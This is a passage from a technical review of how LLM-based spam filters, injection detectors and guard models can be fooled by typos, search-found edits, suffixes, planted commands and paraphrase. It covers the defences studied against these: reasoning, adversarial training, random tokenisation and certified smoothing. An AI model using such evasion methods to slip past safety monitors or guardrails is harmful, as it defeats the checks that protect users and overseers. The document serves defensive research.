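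An attacker's tries are not always independent. A miss rate of 1% could mean that every message has a 1% chance of getting through on each try, or that 1% of messages always get through and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who sends one message 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. Resending an identical text also gains nothing if the detector always gives the same answer. But an attacker who uses each reply to choose the next attempt can do better than with independent guesses.

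A service can limit the number of tries. If it closes an account after five blocked messages, an attacker with a 1% chance per independent try has about a 5% chance of succeeding per account. But the limit doesn't apply to attackers who have downloaded the same model the service uses, because they can make all the failed attempts on their own computer and send only the message that worked.

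## Whether larger models and longer reasoning help

Most people can easily read "cru1se". A model that understood text as well as they do might make few errors on such edits, and detectors would then improve as developers replaced old models with better ones. Howe and colleagues found that larger classifiers were not reliably harder to fool, but they tested no models above 14 billion parameters, and their classifiers gave a label without first reasoning about the message.

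### Random typos in recent models

In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) asked 41 open models to sort 500 voice-assistant requests into 60 intents, such as setting an alarm. The researchers then edited the requests in four ways and looked mainly at the 28 models that had classified more than 30% of the originals correctly. Random typos lowered these models' accuracy by between 1.3 and 25.9 percentage points, and swapping neighbouring words lowered it by 2.2 points on average. Removing punctuation made almost no difference. Converting the text to lowercase did not change accuracy for any of the 28 models, which suggests that the requests were already in lowercase, so this result is weak evidence about capital letters.

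A model's accuracy on clean text was a poor guide to how much accuracy it lost to typos. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate model on the original requests, but typos reduced its accuracy from 71.8% to 60.1%. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a later model of about the same size, fell only from 62.4% to 61.1%. The test used a single random set of typos, so the one-point gap between the two models' accuracy with typos could be chance, but the gap between their losses, 11.7 points and 1.3 points, is probably real.

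Larger models seem to lose somewhat less accuracy when text is edited. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues edited the questions in six multiple-choice tests, for example by adding typos and extra spaces or by splitting words. Averaged across the tests, the most damaging of these word-level edits cost the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 9.4 points and the 70-billion one 7.1, about a quarter less. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points, and GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, lost 9.3. Both date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

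In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, with its reasoning switched off and with high reasoning effort. They added typos to 10% of the words by replacing one letter in each with its neighbour on the keyboard. The table shows accuracy before and after the typos, on 100 questions per task.

| Task | No reasoning | High reasoning effort |
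|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 88% → 77% | 89% → 70% |
| Everyday physical knowledge | 95% → 79% | 91% → 83% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 83% → 77% | 86% → 63% |
| Maths word problems | 97% → 93% | 96% → 87% |
| Average | 90.8% → 81.5% | 90.5% → 75.8% |

Typos lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps, but they could not see inside the model to check. Part of the gap may be chance because there were so few questions, and reasoning reduced the loss on one of the four tasks. Romanou and colleagues found that asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step slightly reduced its loss on three kinds of word-level edit, from 2.8 points to 2.4. Reasoning did not come close to removing the effect of typos in either study.

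Using a larger model to correct the text first was no more reliable. Zhu and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 rewrite misspelled questions before a smaller model answered them. On the yes/no questions, this recovered all the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key typos but none of the accuracy lost to swapped letters. On the maths problems, it recovered no accuracy for either kind of typo. When the smaller model rewrote its own input, its accuracy on misspelled yes/no questions fell from 73% to 13%, because it also changed facts in the passage that the questions depended on.

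### Average loss and the worst case

The damage from a typo depends heavily on where it is. Zhu and colleagues took maths problems that included an irrelevant sentence and swapped letters either in that sentence or in an equally long part that the solution needed. Swaps in the irrelevant sentence lowered scores by 2.5 points, compared with 21 points for swaps in the needed part. Random typos fall in both relevant and irrelevant text, but an attacker can choose to change only the parts that matter.

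When a swap changed a number, 77% of correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. Some of these errors are not flips, because the swap also changed the problem's correct answer, for example by turning 48 into 84.

Average loss also doesn't show how the sensitive edits are distributed across requests. A loss of 1.3 points could mean that 1.3% of requests flip under any edit, or that every request flips under 1.3% of its possible edits. An attacker who searches for edits that work could succeed on every request only in the second case.

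Wolf and colleagues' consistency training almost eliminated the effect of random character changes on OLMo-2-7B but gave little protection against changes found by search.

### Compared with conventional classifiers

If understanding language protected a classifier, an LLM should be harder to fool than a program that understands no language. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, compared the two at labeling records of network connections as normal or as a particular kind of attack. Two conventional classifiers, LightGBM (which combines many decision trees) and a small neural network, read the numbers in each record directly. Seven LLMs, with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters, read the same records as short texts with phrases such as "Duration 30s".

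Li changed only values that the traffic's sender controls, such as the number of bytes sent. A program chose the changes by attacking a separate decision-tree model, and Li then gave the altered records to all the classifiers. The table shows the average attack success rates.

| Dataset | LLMs | LightGBM | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 28.6% | 32.0% | 0.9% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 29.3% | 32.7% | 6.4% |
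| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.1% | 47.8% | 22.2% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54.0% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 30.8% | 44.1% | 3.9% |

The LLMs were easier to fool than LightGBM on two datasets, about the same on two and harder on one. They were easier to fool than the neural network on all five, but Li gives this little weight because changes designed on decision trees probably transfer poorly to that kind of network. Larger LLMs had no clear advantage. On RT-IoT2022, the attack succeeded about 58% of the time against Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, 59% with 14 billion and 47% with 32 billion. On CIC-IDS-2018, the smallest of the three was the hardest to fool.

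LightGBM was also easier to protect. Rounding sender-controlled values to steps of 5% of their range cut the success rate of small changes by 57–60% on LightGBM and by 7% on one LLM, but raised it by 14% on another LLM. Adversarial training reduced successful attacks on LightGBM by at least 97% on two datasets without making it less accurate, but Li did not try it on the LLMs.

These results are only limited evidence about ordinary text. Changing a byte count describes different traffic, whereas "cru1se" is the same word with a different spelling, and Li did not check whether a malicious connection would still work as an attack after the changes. The task also makes little use of an LLM's language ability, and decision trees are well suited to comparing numbers with thresholds.

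Much of the LLMs' weakness here may come from sensitivity to any change in the numbers. On RT-IoT2022, changes found by a search flipped 60.7% of one LLM's correct answers, but random changes of the same size flipped 45.2%. Random edits to a spam message rarely have such a large effect. The comparison gives good reason not to assume that an LLM is harder to fool than a simpler program, but it does not show which is safer for filtering email.

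### Reasoning under attack

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can often choose how much of this reasoning a model does. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini from attacks. They did not train the models on the attacks or, in the text experiments, warn the models about them.

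In the main tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker could write anything between the markers to try to make the model give one of three wrong answers: 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the space with examples of problems answered the way the attacker wanted. Another used a second language model to write the text, allowing it up to 25 attempts and using earlier failures to improve later attempts.

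More examples or more attempts raised the attack success rate. But for any fixed number of either, the rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. When the model did very little reasoning, the rate sometimes rose before falling. Zaremba and colleagues think the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's more complicated instructions, such as multiplying the correct answer by seven. They found a similar decline, to zero in most settings, when they planted commands in a web page the model was using to answer a question.

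Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. More reasoning roughly doubled the average number of attempts they needed per success, from 11.0 at the lowest of five effort levels to 22.6 at the highest, but did not stop them.

Zaremba and colleagues list several exceptions:

- **Ambiguous rules.** When the attacker could reword a harmful request, more reasoning gave little protection. The new wording often removed the harmful purpose, so it was unclear whether answering still broke a rule.
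- **Direct control of vectors.** An attacker who could replace token vectors with arbitrary numbers succeeded almost every time when given enough of them. Users of an ordinary service cannot do this.
- **Less reasoning.** Some text made the model reason for a shorter time, which left it easier to fool. This worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, and a service could watch for unusually short reasoning.
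- **Unproductive reasoning.** At all but the lowest effort level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones. The model seemed to get stuck in loops.
- **Altered images.** More reasoning improved the classification of images with small changes to their pixels, but many errors remained.

The maths tests only loosely resemble a detector's job. All of the attacker's text in those tests was irrelevant, so a model that followed its instructions could discard it, whereas a spam filter has to judge the attacker's text. The result therefore applies more directly to planted commands, which had already failed against Jev, than to the short suffixes that succeeded.

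The image test is closer to a small text edit, since the model had to classify an image the attacker had slightly altered. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of wrong answers fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning. Some of those answers would have been wrong even without the attack.

### Later tests of reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found that small open models can also become more robust when they reason for longer. But if the attacker could see the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A detector that returns only a label avoids the simplest form of this problem, though some attacks can extract hidden reasoning.

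Reasoning also makes a model's answers more consistent when a question is reworded. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on questions about what is in front of or behind something else, each in two equivalent forms. With low reasoning effort, the answers to the two forms agreed 16.8 percentage points more often than with no reasoning. On the longest questions, however, even at high effort the model was 94% accurate on the original form and only 65% accurate on the equivalent one.

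Longer reasoning may help some models and hurt others. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) added false but authoritative-sounding statements to medical questions. With more reasoning, one kind of statement misled GPT-5.4 in 36.1% of cases, down from 39.6%. But the same kind misled Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, a small Google model, in 54.0% of cases, up from 37.5%, even though the model became more accurate on the original questions. A false medical claim is a much larger change than a typo, so this is evidence about reasoning in general more than about small edits.

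### Reasoning may need a robust model to start with

McDonald and colleagues propose that these results are mixed because reasoning helps a model resist an attack only if the model still represents the altered input well enough to follow its instructions. If so, extra computation should help most when the altered input resembles something in the model's training data, as it does after adversarial training.

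The researchers tested this on three related models that answer questions about images. One had no adversarial training, one had a little and one had a lot. The model had to name the shape, colour or texture of an object, and the prompt told it to trust a written description over the image if the two conflicted. To add computation, they repeated the description up to five times. A program with access to the weights then altered the pixels until the model gave a particular wrong answer.

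When the attack could make large changes to the pixels, the description and its repetitions raised the average number of steps it needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model with no adversarial training, from 6.7 to 9.2 for the model with a little, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the model with the most. When the researchers allowed only smaller changes, the increase was larger for the model with a little adversarial training, from 18.8 to 27.2. This fits the idea that the input has to stay fairly close to the training data.

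In a second test, the models classified 200 altered photographs with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 points for the model without adversarial training and by 9.5 and 11 points for the other two. These gains are only 13, 19 and 22 photographs, so the differences between them are weak evidence that adversarial training makes reasoning more helpful. Much larger models without adversarial training also gained little from reasoning. One with 90 billion parameters went from 27.0% to 27.5%, and one with 72 billion went from 13.0% to 18.0%.

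All of these experiments used images. The hypothesis might explain why reasoning did not protect GPT-5.4 from typos, since a misspelling can turn a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, but none of these studies tested that. A direct test would be to train a text classifier on edits found by search and measure whether reasoning then helps it more than it helps a copy without that training.

### What reasoning costs a detector

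Jev answers in 70 to 500 milliseconds, enough time for a model that writes 100 tokens a second to produce at most 50 tokens. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of how reliably models answer, Claude Opus 5.5 used about 250 reasoning tokens at low effort and about 5,200 at maximum effort, which would take 2.5 seconds and 52 seconds at that speed.

A strict limit on output can stop a reasoning model from answering. Ganesh and colleagues allowed 20 output tokens per request, and one small reasoning model scored 0% because it used them all before it reached a label. A 3-billion-parameter model in the same study took about 21 milliseconds per request when it answered without written reasoning.

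Guard models may gain little from the extra time that reasoning takes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that returns only a label and is about 100 times faster than one that reasons. When the researchers made the reasoning guard write its reasoning again, its verdict on text changed only 2.5% of the time, and longer reasoning was no more likely to lead to a correct verdict. They suggest that the verdict is largely determined before the reasoning begins. If so, an edit that changes the initial verdict would probably change the final one too.

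*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a small classifier matched a much larger reasoning guard, and that adding reasoning to the same underlying model did not improve its accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The paper notes that current tests may be too easy for reasoning to help. Reasoning could also help more against edits found by searching for ones that fool the model than it does on ordinary inputs.

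A possible compromise is to do the extra computation in the model's internal vectors instead of in words. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that this greatly reduces a guard model's delay while keeping the robustness of written reasoning. But *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to study how robust such models are.

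The acceptable delay depends on the detector's job. A mail server can hold a message for several seconds without anyone noticing, but the same delay before every action of an AI agent would make the agent much slower. A developer could use a slower reasoning model only when the detector is uncertain, but the injection detectors that Biswas tested were highly confident about the attacks they missed, so those attacks would never reach the slower model. Using the slower model when the stakes are high, such as for large payments, avoids this problem because the choice doesn't depend on the detector's score.

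Slower answers would also delay an attacker who searches by querying the detector, though perhaps not by much. Liu and colleagues' search against Jev tried 64 variations at a time, so 2,000 queries make about 31 batches. If each answer took five seconds and the service processed a whole batch at once, the search would finish in under three minutes.

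## Training, tokenisation changes and guaranteed limits

Some edits still flip a classifier's label even when the model is larger or reasons for longer. A developer can also train the classifier on edited texts, or build it so that a proof rules out any flip within a certain number of edits. Training on edited texts adds little or no delay when the classifier is in use, but it doesn't guarantee that the label will stay the same. The proofs so far cover only a few edits, and building a classifier to support them usually makes it slower or less accurate.

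### Training against the worst edit

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, *θ*, to make its loss small on the training texts. The loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low score. Adversarial training tries to make the loss small on the worst edited version of each text:

min<sub>*θ*</sub> Σ<sub>(*S*, *y*)</sub> max<sub>*S′* within *k* edits of *S*</sub> loss(*θ*, *S′*, *y*)

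Here *S* is a training text and *y* is its correct label. The maximisation finds the attacker's edit that is worst for the current model, and the minimisation is ordinary training on the edited text. Changing the weights changes which edit is worst, so training has to keep repeating the attack.

The simple spam filter from earlier shows the effect. It gave "free" a weight of 2.1, "cruise" 1.8 and "claim" 0.9, and scored "Claim your free cruise today." at 1.7. Misspelling "free" lowered the score to −0.4, and the email got through. Suppose training can redistribute the three weights but has to keep their total at 4.8. The best defence against an attacker who can misspell one word is to give each word a weight of 1.6. The email still scores 1.7, but misspelling any one word lowers the score only to 0.1, a spam probability of 52%, so the email goes to junk. Misspelling two words lowers the score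 to −1.5, and the email still gets through.

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a real model, because even a short message has too many edited versions to try. Training therefore uses a quick attack instead, and the model learns nothing about edits that the attack doesn't find. That may be why the classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained on messages with text added at the end stayed vulnerable to text added at the start.

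A substitute method needs less computation because it doesn't search through texts. It shifts the token vectors a small distance in the direction that raises the loss most, which takes one gradient step, and trains the classifier on the result. The shifted vectors usually match no real token, so any protection against real edits is indirect.

### What carries over from one attack to another

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compares several of these methods on three kinds of model. A retriever finds passages that may answer a search query, a reranker sorts those passages by relevance, and a reward model scores a chatbot's replies while the chatbot is in training. All three score texts, and an attack succeeds when editing a bad text makes it outscore a good one.

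The researchers trained versions of each model on random character and word edits, on token swaps chosen with the gradient, on shifted vectors, and on texts with irrelevant material added. For most of the text edits, they added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

penalty = *w* × max(0, score of edited text − score of original)²

An edit that raises the score by 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.25*w*, and an edit that lowers it adds none. The weight *w* sets how much robustness matters relative to ordinary accuracy.

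The tests used much stronger attacks than training did. Training used one step per text, while the test search tried 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. A separate test added an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage and counted any rise in the score as a success.

The table shows results for rerankers built on Qwen3-0.6B. The first three results columns give the attack success rate followed by the average number of steps, counting a failed search as 512 steps.

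| Training | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps that fit the context | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% / 122 | 97.9% / 62 | 93.8% / 88 | 21.1% |
| Character and word edits | 75.6% / 270 | 95.2% / 106 | 90.7% / 115 | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% / 202 | 88.3% / 178 | 91.4% / 111 | 21.8% |
| Shifted vectors | 91.1% / 168 | 97.6% / 76 | 94.9% / 91 | 20.1% |
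| Added text | 96.2% / 112 | 100% / 52 | 95.9% / 83 | 0.2% |
| All four | 80.8% / 273 | 94.5% / 151 | 92.4% / 116 | 0.3% |

Training on one kind of small edit gave some protection against the others, but almost none against an added sentence. Training on added text nearly eliminated that weakness but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with small edits. Combining all four methods kept most of the benefit of each.

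The pattern differed between models, so a developer can't assume that protection measured on one kind of model will carry over to another. On reward models, training on added text also helped against edits, cutting the success rate of character and word edits from 93.3% to 85.0%. The combined training cut the success rate of gradient-guided swaps from 95.3% to 64.7%, but swaps that fit the context still succeeded 97.0% of the time.

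The success rates stay high because Tamber and colleagues allowed the attacker many steps, having found that lower limits made the models look misleadingly robust. Several hundred edits can replace most of a passage, so many of these successes are not small edits. For an attacker limited to a few dozen steps, the rise in the average number of steps from 122 to 273 may matter more than the modest fall in the success rate.

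This protection had little effect on accuracy. The combined training raised the reranker's average score on standard search tests from 61.5 to 62.4 and lowered the reward model's average accuracy from 63.3% to 62.9%. It also helped when the reward model was used to train a chatbot. A chatbot in training acts much like an attacker because it learns to write whatever scores well, including bad replies that the reward model overrates. With the more robust reward model, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot wrote the better reply in 46.5% of comparisons and the worse one in 42.5%, as judged by another language model.

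None of the methods made any model fully robust to any attack. Similarly, a guard model from October 2026 almost always resisted the attacks covered in its training, but an adaptive search still defeated it on 47 of 50 items.

### Training with random tokenisation

Misspellings do some of their damage by producing unfamiliar tokens. A developer can make such tokens familiar to the model by splitting the training texts into tokens at random places. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how to choose the splits. An existing method, StochasTok, repeatedly picks a token and splits it into two smaller ones from the vocabulary. It can't produce every possible tokenisation of a text. For example, if the vocabulary contains "re", "vol" and "ution" but neither "revol" nor "volution", no series of two-way splits turns "revolution" into those three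 pieces. It also produces some tokenisations more often than others. The researchers wrote a sampler that gives an equal chance to every tokenisation with a given number of extra tokens.

They fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 94.0% of questions correctly with standard tokens, 64.2% when the text was split into tokens at random, and 6.1% when a search chose the splits to cause errors. Fine-tuning on uniformly sampled splits instead raised accuracy under the same attack to 69.6%. Accuracy on standard tokens stayed between about 94% and 96%, and the model runs as fast as before because it still receives standard tokens in use.

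Putting the randomness in the prompt instead was less effective. When the prompt gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten solved examples with random cuts, its accuracy on randomly cut letter questions rose from 72.3% to 80.7%.

Letter questions probably exaggerate the benefit, because they depend unusually heavily on how a word is split into tokens. On six sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions, random splits lowered the larger model's accuracy by only 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points, so there was little loss to reverse. The attack also changed only the tokens, which the sender of an email usually can't choose. Steger and colleagues did not test changes to the characters. Their method may, like consistency training, help much less against misspellings found by search than against random ones.

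### A small module that corrects a guard model

Retraining a large guard model takes a lot of computation. In *Gamma-Guard*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025) left the model's weights unchanged and inserted a small trainable module. To find where an attack takes effect in Llama Guard, they first measured the probability of "unsafe" after each of its 32 layers. The probabilities for original and attacked texts looked the same up to layer 27 and then separated. But the token vectors already differed at the input, so the researchers concluded that a small early disturbance grows as it passes through the model and is best corrected near the start.

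The module changes each token's vector *x* as follows:

corrected *x* = *x* + *γ* Δ(*x*)

Δ is a small network that compresses the 4,096 numbers in the vector to 512, sets the negative ones to zero, and expands the result back to 4,096. The factor *γ* starts at or near zero, so the guard model initially behaves as before, and training increases the correction only where it helps. Two further parts adjust how much the tokens draw on one another in some later layers and filter out rapid variations in the vectors of the first few layers. Together they increase the parameter count by less than 0.1% and the response time by about 2%.

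The researchers trained the module on 600 texts, half of them attacked. They trained its output towards the original guard model's verdict, presumably on the unedited text, since copying the verdict on the attacked text would preserve the mistake. Llama Guard 3's average accuracy over 12 attacks rose from 3% to 94% on one dataset, from 2% to 92% on another, and from 22% to 87% on a third. On five of the attacks, correcting only the input vectors gave 58–72% accuracy, and also adjusting every fifth layer raised this to 94–98%.

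The module lowered accuracy on unedited texts from 100% to 92% on all three datasets. Accuracy started at 100% because the test kept only labels on which Llama Guard 3, a commercial moderation service and a person all agreed. The module therefore reversed 8% of the guard model's correct verdicts. A service that screens mostly harmless requests would risk these errors on every request, whether or not an attacker had edited it.

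The gains probably also overstate the protection in practice. The training texts came from the same three datasets as the test texts, and Lv and colleagues report no attack designed against the module itself. An attacker with the weights can compute gradients through the module as easily as through the rest of the model. The module did worst against attacks that rewrote whole sentences, with accuracy of 73% and 66% for two such attacks on the third dataset.

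### Deleting words and taking a vote

The results so far depend on which attacks the researchers tried, whereas a certificate is a guarantee that covers every edit within a stated distance. Randomised smoothing, the most widely used way to get a certificate, classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote.

For text, the program makes many copies of a message and deletes each word of each copy with probability *p*. It classifies what is left of each copy and returns the most common label. Suppose that a share *μ* of the copies of a spam message get the label "spam", and that an attacker then replaces *r* words. The following steps give a limit on how much the vote can change:

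1. In a share *p*<sup>*r*</sup> of the copies, the random deletions remove all *r* words that the attacker changed. What remains is the same as if the attacker had done nothing, so the classifier gives these copies the same labels as before.
2. The other copies, a share of 1 − *p*<sup>*r*</sup>, contain at least one changed word. In the worst case, all of them had voted "spam" and all of them now vote "not spam".
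3. The share of votes for "spam" after the attack is therefore at least *μ* − (1 − *p*<sup>*r*</sup>).

As long as this number is above one half, no choice of *r* replacements can change the label. With a deletion rate of 90% and 95% of the copies voting "spam", the guarantee runs out after five words:

| Words replaced | Copies with every changed word deleted | Guaranteed share for "spam" |
|---|---|---|
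| 1 | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 67.9% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 54.0% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 48.1% |

By similar reasoning, the certificate covers up to six insertions or 21 deletions. Replacements are the hardest case, so it covers any mixture of up to five edits. The proof depends only on the vote, so it works for a classifier of any size or design, including one the developer can only query.

A higher deletion rate allows a larger guaranteed distance. At 50%, even a unanimous vote can't guarantee the label against one replaced word. At 90%, it can guarantee the label against six replacements, and at 95% against 13. But the classifier then has very little text to use. "Claim your free cruise today." has only five words, and at a deletion rate of 90% about 59% of its copies would be empty. The method suits long messages in which many different words point to the same label.

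### AdaptDel

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the deletion rate with the length of the text. For spam, its standard setting deletes 90% of the words in messages of up to about 230 words. In longer messages it deletes enough to leave about 23 words on average, so it deletes 95% of a 460-word message.

This complicates the proof because an attacker who inserts words makes the message longer, which changes its deletion rate. Copies of the original and edited messages then no longer occur with the same probability. The researchers solve this by considering the worst classifier consistent with the observed vote, one whose correct answers fall on the copies that the attack makes rarest. A variant called AdaptDel+ searches for the best deletion rate for each range of lengths.

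The table gives accuracy on unedited texts, followed by the average certified distance in words, with misclassified texts counted as zero. For the tests, the researchers trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on texts with words deleted.

| Task | No smoothing | Fixed 90% deletion | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of reviews (five levels) | 69.3% | 58.6% / 0.75 | 57.0% / 0.99 | 56.2% / 0.77 |
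| Film reviews | 93.5% | 88.3% / 2.35 | 88.0% / 2.86 | 88.1% / 2.77 |
| Spam | 98.0% | 97.8% / 5.03 | 97.7% / 6.25 | 96.9% / 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.2% / 4.94 | 97.9% / 5.65 | 95.1% / 10.69 |

In spam filtering, guaranteeing correct results against changes to an average of 12 words lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, in messages that averaged 228 words. In predicting star ratings, a guarantee covering one word or less lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points. The few words left are apparently enough to recognise most spam but not to tell a three-star review from a four-star one.

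These distances count whole words, so changing any number of letters within a word counts as one edit. Splitting a word with a space counts as two, a replacement and an insertion. The guarantee therefore covers the trick that turned "charming" into "ch rming" and defeated two spelling-based defences, at least for many messages. Added text reaches the limit faster. The suffixes that flipped Jev's answers were 5 to 29 tokens long, so even an average guarantee of 12 words would probably not cover the longest of them.

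The guarantee holds with 95% confidence because the program can't classify every possible copy. Instead, it estimates the vote from 4,000 random copies and uses a cautious lower limit. It uses another 1,000 copies to choose the label. On a processor built for AI, the whole process took 2.1 to 4.1 seconds per text with AdaptDel and 1.8 to 2.5 seconds with AdaptDel+. A mail server could delay each message by a few seconds, but processing millions of messages a day this way would need a lot of hardware.

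Huang and colleagues also ran five published attacks on 200 texts from each of three tasks. On spam, AdaptDel's accuracy under attack stayed between 93.5% and 94.5%, while an adversarially trained model's fell to 51.0% against TextFooler. On film reviews, TextFooler reduced AdaptDel's accuracy to 48.5% and the adversarially trained model's to 10.0%. The researchers counted an attack as a failure if it had not succeeded within 3,000 queries or two hours. Part of the difference may come from the time limit, which favours AdaptDel because it classifies 100 copies of the text for every query.

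Some certificates cover only word replacements, so they don't hold if an attacker inserts even one word. *CluCERT* (December 2025) certifies language models against word substitutions, as does the older RanMASK, which hides random words instead of deleting them. In the same tests on spam, RanMASK's guarantee covered an average of 5.09 replaced words and took about 14 seconds per text.

### Bounding how fast the score can change

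The vote is slow because it takes thousands of runs of the classifier. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, describe a method called LipsLev that needs only one. It relies on a number *G*, the most that a single character edit can change the gap between two labels' scores. If the correct label leads by a margin *m*, the attacker needs at least *m* / *G* edits to close the gap:

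certified distance = *m* / *G*, rounded down

Suppose a classifier scores an email 2.0 for "spam" and 0.5 for "not spam", a margin of 1.5. If each edit can change the margin by at most 0.6, two edits can reduce it by at most 1.2, so they can't change the label.

The method calculates *G* by multiplying together how much each layer can magnify a difference in its input. For example, three layers that can each double a difference give a factor of eight. The product is usually far too large to be useful, so the researchers divide each layer's output by that layer's factor during training, which keeps *G* at or below 1.

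On news topics, the most accurate version of the classifier was right on 74.8% of unedited items. LipsLev certified 38.8% of all items against any one-character edit and 13.9% against any two, taking about a hundredth of a second per item. Trying every one-character edit took 29 seconds per item, and trying every combination of two was impractical. LipsLev doesn't use sampling, so its guarantee avoids the 5% chance of error that comes with smoothing.

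Trying every one-character edit showed that 62.1% of the items were safe from any such edit, so LipsLev's cautious bound missed more than a third of the safe items. Charmer, the search from earlier sections, tries only the most promising positions. It left 62.2% of the items unflipped, so on these classifiers it found nearly every one-edit flip that existed.

On short film reviews, limiting *G* lowered the same small network's accuracy from about 87% to about 67%. With ordinary training, LipsLev could certify none of the network's answers. The proof covers only convolutional networks, an older and simpler design that here read text one character at a time. Extending it to current language models is hard because nobody has worked out how much a one-character edit can change a tokeniser's output, and because the standard way these models combine information across tokens has no fixed limit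 on how much it can magnify a difference.

### A cheaper certificate with a weaker guarantee

ProxC, the method in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), keeps the vote but runs the compute-heavy certificate only in advance. In daily use, it replaces the certificate with a quick check that deletes words from the incoming text once, runs the classifier on the result, and approves the original label if the classifier's score for that label is above a threshold.

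To set the threshold, the developer runs the full certificate on a few hundred ordinary texts, which need no labels. An edit might flip the label of any text that fails, so approving that text counts as a possible mistake. The developer then chooses the lowest threshold at which such approvals are rare enough, with an allowance for attackers editing future texts. Choosing the label still takes a vote of 50 copies, so each text needs 51 runs of the classifier instead of 2,000.

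The quick check, ProxC, approves fewer texts than the full certificate. On news items, ProxC approved 70.7% of texts against one inserted token and 23.9% against three, while the full certificate covered 89.3% and 61.8%. A developer can send the texts that ProxC rejects to the full certificate, which recovers the lost coverage but loses most of the saving in computation. In one test on images, this combination needed an average of 829 runs.

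The larger sacrifice is that ProxC's guarantee limits an average, whereas an ordinary certificate applies to the specific text being classified. With the standard setting, no more than 5% of future texts should be both flipped by an edit and approved by the check. This can be a very weak guarantee for a detector. If 2% of incoming messages are spam, an attacker could get every one of them flipped and approved without breaking the 5% limit.

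The guarantee also assumes that future texts, before any edits, come from the same mix as the texts used to set the threshold. It covers attackers who edit individual texts, but not those who change the mix, as spammers do whenever they start a new campaign. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest resetting the threshold on recent texts when the mix changes. They also suggest using the method where a limited error rate is acceptable, such as when auditing a large dataset or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

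### Edits outside every certificate

A certificate covers only edits within its distance. If a message's label is guaranteed for up to five word edits, a sixth may flip it. Barracuda's spam emails, which contained whole hidden stories, are far outside any distance in these studies.

A certificate also guarantees only that edits within a certain distance won't change the classifier's label, so if the original message is mislabelled, it stays mislabelled after those edits. Some of those edits, such as inserting "not", can change the correct label. A larger certified distance can therefore make the classifier wrong more often on tasks that depend on single words.

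Rewording is the opposite problem, because it keeps the meaning but changes most of the words. "We are giving you a holiday at sea" makes much the same offer as "Claim your free cruise today", but the two share no words and are eight word edits apart. Biswas found that paraphrasing prompt injections works against detectors. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for changes that preserve meaning. Certifying a larger distance would not fix this. A guarantee covering eight word edits to "Claim your free cruise today" would require the classifier to give the same label to every message of up to eight words, including "See you at the meeting", which would make it useless.
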